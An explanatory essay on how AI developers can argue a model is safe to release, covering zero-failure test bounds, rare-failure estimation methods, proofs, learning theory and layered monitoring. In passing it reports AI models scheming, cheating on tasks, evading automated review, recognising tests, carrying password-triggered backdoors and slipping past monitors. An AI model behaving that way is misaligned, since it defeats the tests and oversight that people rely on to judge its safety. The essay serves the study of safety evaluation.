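A company cannot train a model on every input, so it must decide on incomplete evidence whether the model is safe enough to release. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers present such evidence in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI model, the argument usually rests on claims that the developer tested the model and found no failures, trained it on good behaviour, or proved something about it. Each claim needs a premise that the developer may be unable to supply.

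### "We tested it and found nothing"

Suppose a company gives a finished model n tasks, drawn independently from the same source as the tasks it will meet in use, and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of passing, and the company can claim with 95% confidence that

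failure rate ≤ 3/n.

The derivation does not depend on how the model was trained or how many weights it has, because the test concerns a single hypothesis fixed beforehand. When there are no failures, the rule also gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality. For 10,000 trials, the limits are 0.03% and 1.2% respectively.

| Clean trials | Limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses |
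|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | up to 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | up to 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | up to 1 |

Published tests are often far smaller than those in the last two rows. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a model trained against scheming. By the rule, the rate could still be about 1 in 930. The paper also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get round an automated review. It argues that a result of zero does not establish the true rate.

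The limit holds only if the judge, human or automated, notices every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Counting repeated runs of the same prompt can also make the limit too low. Suppose the company runs 10,000 prompts 300 times each and sees 3 million clean answers. Suppose also that the model always fails on one type of prompt, which makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts in real use. There is a 90% chance that the 10,000 test prompts include none of that type. The company would then report a limit of one in a million when the true rate is ten times as high. To cover failures that depend on the prompt, n has to be the number of prompts, which gives a limit of 3 in 10,000.

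The rule also fails if the inputs shift after the test or the model can recognise that it is being tested, as described in the previous section.

### Choosing and repairing after the test

Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 4 in 10,000, and tests each on its own 10,000 tasks. Each version has a 1.8% chance of having no failures in its test, but there is a 31% chance that at least one of the 20 will have none. If the company releases that version and claims a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000, the claim is false.

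The company can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% among the 20 versions, which raises the limit from 3/n to ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n. This is the finite-class formula again, with 20 hypotheses. With a million versions, the limit would still be only about 17/n, provided the company fixed all of them before the test and counts every one.

Retraining on the failures is more damaging. Suppose a test finds five failures in 10,000 tasks, and engineers train the model on the correct answers to those five until it passes the same test. A model that had only memorised the five answers would pass, but it would still fail about 5 in 10,000 new tasks. It would have a 0.7% chance of getting through a fresh test of 10,000 tasks without a failure.

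Engineers can reuse the old tasks if they learn only whether each version passed or failed. The corrected rule then applies with the number of versions they tried, because they could have reached no others. If they read the failing answers and train on them, the next version can depend on the test in too many ways to count.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can raise the failure rate by any amount. For a safety-critical program, evidence from before a repair therefore applies to the new version only if there is an argument that the repair did no harm.

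### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when software began to perform critical tasks in aircraft. A common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

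Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could do better by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

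Systems that receive few inputs in use and can be tested much faster are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because a developer can run many copies in parallel. Computing time is then less of an obstacle than finding millions of realistic tasks and judging the answers correctly.

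Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a clean record will continue. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of t further uses without a failure, after t₀ clean ones, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 3 million clean trials, the chance that the next 3 million will also be clean is 50%, and the chance that the next billion will be is 0.3%. An observer with good reasons to expect a very reliable system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

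In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

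Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by September 2026, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock called for, but their formula applies only if nobody died, and Waymo was changing its software during those miles. By Waymo's count, the cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

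Claims about common failures need far fewer miles than claims about rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, enough to give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. That supports a claim about how often the cars crash, but a car that rarely crashes could still have unusually severe crashes.

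A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. No one would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. The participant accepts that strong safety claims are still hard to prove, because the confidence that safe driving can justify depends heavily on how confident we already were that the car was safe.

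### Estimating failures too rare to see

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect behaviour that nobody saw during development to become prominent in use, because people use language models on such a large scale. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures.

A language model samples its words at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a given query produces the bad behaviour, called the *elicitation probability*. A developer can estimate it even if no bad answer has yet appeared, for instance by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence.

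Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall like a power of n. Suppose that it halves whenever n grows tenfold:

| Worst query in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
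| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A test with 1,000 queries would probably show no failures here, but the trend in its highest probabilities can be used to predict failures among 100,000 queries. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on several versions of Claude, using queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries instead of the worst ones was too low 72% of the time.

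These forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while popular models receive billions. The forecasts also assume that the trend seen in testing continues. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a certain password, queries without the password may give no sign of it. The 3/n rule doesn't assume a trend, so its limit would still hold for such a model.

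Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often rare failures occur by making them common. Their main example is a model fine-tuned to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. It occasionally writes an ordinary comparison instead, and the running time of that comparison can leak information. Directly measuring the failure rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand runs.

Their method, ALE, compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each next token. Fine-tuning moved these probabilities in some direction, and ALE moves them the opposite way, back through the original model and beyond. Let α be the position along this path, with the fine-tuned model at −1 and the original at 0. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. The probabilities of the tokens in those failed answers also show how fast the failure rate is changing with α.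 ALE then extends a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the model of interest:

estimated rate at β = measured rate at α × e^(slope × (β − α)).

With a slope of 1.7, for instance, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.12 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1 in 95,000. If the true average slope along the path were 1.5, the rate would be three times the estimate.

In 37 of 41 tests, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured failure rate. It needed no more than about 1,000 judged answers to estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. But a developer has to say in advance which failure to look for, and the estimate covers only the prompts tested. ALE also requires access to both models, and it works only if the failure becomes common as α increases.

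Other methods divide a rare event into more likely steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method scores how close an output is to the failure and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each score level to the next. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure each step. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead allocate more samples to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activity. Both methods depend on a signal that rises before the failure happens.

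### Scores on a fixed set of tests

Suppose a model answers 480 of 500 questions correctly on a single try. The developer then repeats each question several times in slightly different wording, and the model answers only 420 correctly every time. It got the other 60 of those 480 wrong at least once when they were reworded.

Which failure rate suits a safety claim depends on who chooses the attempts. If each user asks once, the single-try failure rate is the share of bad answers. An attacker can keep asking, so even if that rate is low, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts. It also grows with the number of steps in a long task.

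The choice of test cases also matters. Suppose a testing company tests two AI agents on the same 25 scenarios and records how often each cheats on its task. The first cheats in 0.8% of runs and the second in 60%. Since both faced the same scenarios, such a large difference is good evidence that the second agent cheats far more readily in similar situations.

The figures do not give the rate of cheating in ordinary work if the company picked the scenarios itself instead of drawing them at random from real tasks. An average of 0.8% could also mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. More runs would measure the rate in each scenario more precisely but would add no new scenarios. Even if the 25 were a random sample and a model never cheated in any of them, it could still cheat in up to 11% of all scenarios.

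### "We trained it on good behaviour"

A company needs a theorem to infer good behaviour in use from good training examples. Such theorems exist for inputs from the same source as the examples, but they require much more data than a test. Suppose the company chooses a published model in advance, its changes to that model fit in a file of 100,000 bits, and the changed model reproduces every training example correctly. The company would need about 69 billion independent examples to show by the finite-class formula that the failure rate is at most one in a million, compared with 3 million for a test.

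For inputs unlike the examples, the company would need a theorem that training selects the intended rule from all the rules that fit the examples. No such theorem exists even for very simple cases. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists one such case as an open problem, a one-dimensional version of the coin game described earlier. A two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play, and the coin is in a random place in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability that the trained network still moves right when the coin is to its left.

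For linear rules, we know how many varied episodes are enough in this game. The number depends on how the designer codes the inputs, just as the spam filter's behaviour changed when an engineer swapped two codes. For networks of finite width, Levine describes the problem as open at every ε, even with only two hidden units. To use a similar result for a real model, a company would still have to know which unintended rules to vary the data against.

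A company may also argue that its training method has produced safe models before. Littlewood and Strigini analyse this kind of argument for software. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time, after n successes in n attempts, is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten safe models, the formula gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of being safe, or about 92%. This assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software. It also assumes that the earlier models really were safe, which the company may know only from tests like those above.

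### "We proved it"

A mathematical proof can cover every input, however rare, without assuming anything about where the inputs come from. For example, a machine-checkable proof can show that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could not show this, because there are far too many inputs to try. Such proofs can take a lot of work; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

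If an AI model writes the library and its proof, the proof is about the software, not the model. A simple program can check each step of the proof, so a company could use an untrusted model to write code and accept only code that comes with a proof of the required property. This avoids the question of how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, but only for tasks whose requirements someone can write down precisely.

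In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Their proposal combines a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. For a system that controls a power grid, the model could describe how currents respond to switching, and the specification could forbid any line from carrying more than its rated load.

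Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that for many of the dangers people worry about, nobody has a model of the physical world accurate enough for the proof to be a strong guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini expected in 1993 that better techniques would reduce errors in proofs, but they pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, a grid controller could satisfy its specification exactly and still overload a line whose real capacity had fallen in a heatwave.

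The specification can be wrong too. Levine imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians and returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the user intended. A specification for the spam filter can fail in the same way. A company can easily prove that a short program placed around the filter never blocks a message from anyone in the address book, whatever the network inside does. If a fraudster then takes over an employee's account, the program will still meet its specification when it lets the fraudulent offers through.

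Engineers know how to write a formal specification for some properties, such as memory safety. To specify "does not deceive the user", they would need a formal definition of what information the model has and what the user will come to believe. Proofs give the strongest support to claims about limits on what a system can do, such as which files it can open or how much money it can spend, because engineers can state these limits without describing the model's reasoning.

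### Whether better theory would help

Simon and colleagues hope that theory will eventually provide rigorous foundations for work on AI safety. They call the theory they see emerging *learning mechanics*, by analogy with physics, and expect it to predict overall features of training, such as how the loss falls as models grow. They argue that it would help with safety because governments will probably have to regulate AI, and a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate.

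In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC doubts that the results of learning mechanics will be useful for safety claims. LawrenceC writes that the main practical success so far is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, and that simpler reasoning can produce those rules too. Learning mechanics also does not aim to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it offers no tool for auditing one. This matters particularly for rare failures, because even if a theory predicts the average loss to within 0.1%, two models that fit the prediction equally well can still differ in what they do once in a million uses.

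A commenter on the review suggests that theorists should study data instead. The commenter takes the failure of sophisticated learning theories to explain the best language models as a sign that much of the explanation lies in the data. LawrenceC replies that how well a model generalises also depends on its inductive bias, and questions why a theory of data would be more useful than earlier theories.

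Jesse Hoogland also starts from data in his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He argues that every practical method of alignment is an ordinary training method with different data, so developers need to know how data shape what a model learns. He compares the present to the early days of steam power, when engineers improved engines by trial and error, boilers exploded, and the theory of heat came later.

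Hoogland thinks singular learning theory already answers how Bayesian learners generalise to inputs from the training distribution, subject to some conditions about the limit of infinite data. For small shifts away from that distribution, he proposes calculating how fast a behaviour changes as the mixture of training data changes, then extrapolating linearly. Larger shifts would need higher-order terms, and he hopes a few will be enough, as they often are in physics.

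In the coin game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels changed the agent's behaviour a great deal. A straight-line estimate can easily go wrong when a small change in the data has such a large effect. It can also go wrong when it spans an abrupt switch between solutions, of the kind singular learning theory predicts.

Hoogland acknowledges that two models can behave identically in training and differently in use, and wants to tell them apart by their internal structure. His working hypothesis is that the shape of the loss around a trained network reflects the algorithm it has learned. In small language models, he and his colleagues have used this shape to identify groups of components that work together. Levine, who is more guarded, writes that nothing in the theory ensures that the selected solution is the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that imitates it on the training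 distribution.

If this research succeeds, knowledge of a model's algorithm could provide evidence of how the model would behave on inputs that no one thought to test. But that knowledge would have to be detailed enough to rule out a small exception, such as different behaviour when the input contains a particular password, and researchers are far from understanding large models in that much detail.

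### Combining the evidence

A safety case usually relies on several safeguards. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task in 1,000, and a second model, which monitors the agent, misses one harmful action in 1,000. If the two fail independently, harm gets through once in a million tasks. But some situations are hard for both. If a tenth of the agent's harmful actions are of a kind the monitor cannot recognise, harm gets through at least once in 10,000 tasks.

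Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams. In experiments, the combined systems were more reliable than single versions, but much less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. A reliability claim for such a system therefore needs an estimate of how dependent the failures are. Measuring this directly means testing the whole system, and a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate then again needs 3 million trials without a failure.

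Littlewood and Strigini also warn that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. In principle, Bayesian reasoning can combine a good record for the training method with a clean test. They found that the combined evidence is stronger than either alone, but not dramatically so.

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report concluding that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 carrying out sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic based this judgement on several lines of evidence, not on a probability derived from a theorem. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by experts from many countries, warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how models will behave in the real world.

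A company can also make its claim easier to support by limiting how much people use the model. After 3 million clean trials that resemble real use, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million. If it first allows only 30,000 uses, the chance of any failure at that rate is about 3%, compared with near certainty for a billion uses. Clean uses then count as further trials, provided that someone would notice a failure and that later users resemble the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly update their forecasts during deployment to estimate how much longer the risk will stay low. A gradual release still exposes people to failures that testing missed, so it suits cases where the company can detect and reverse failures.
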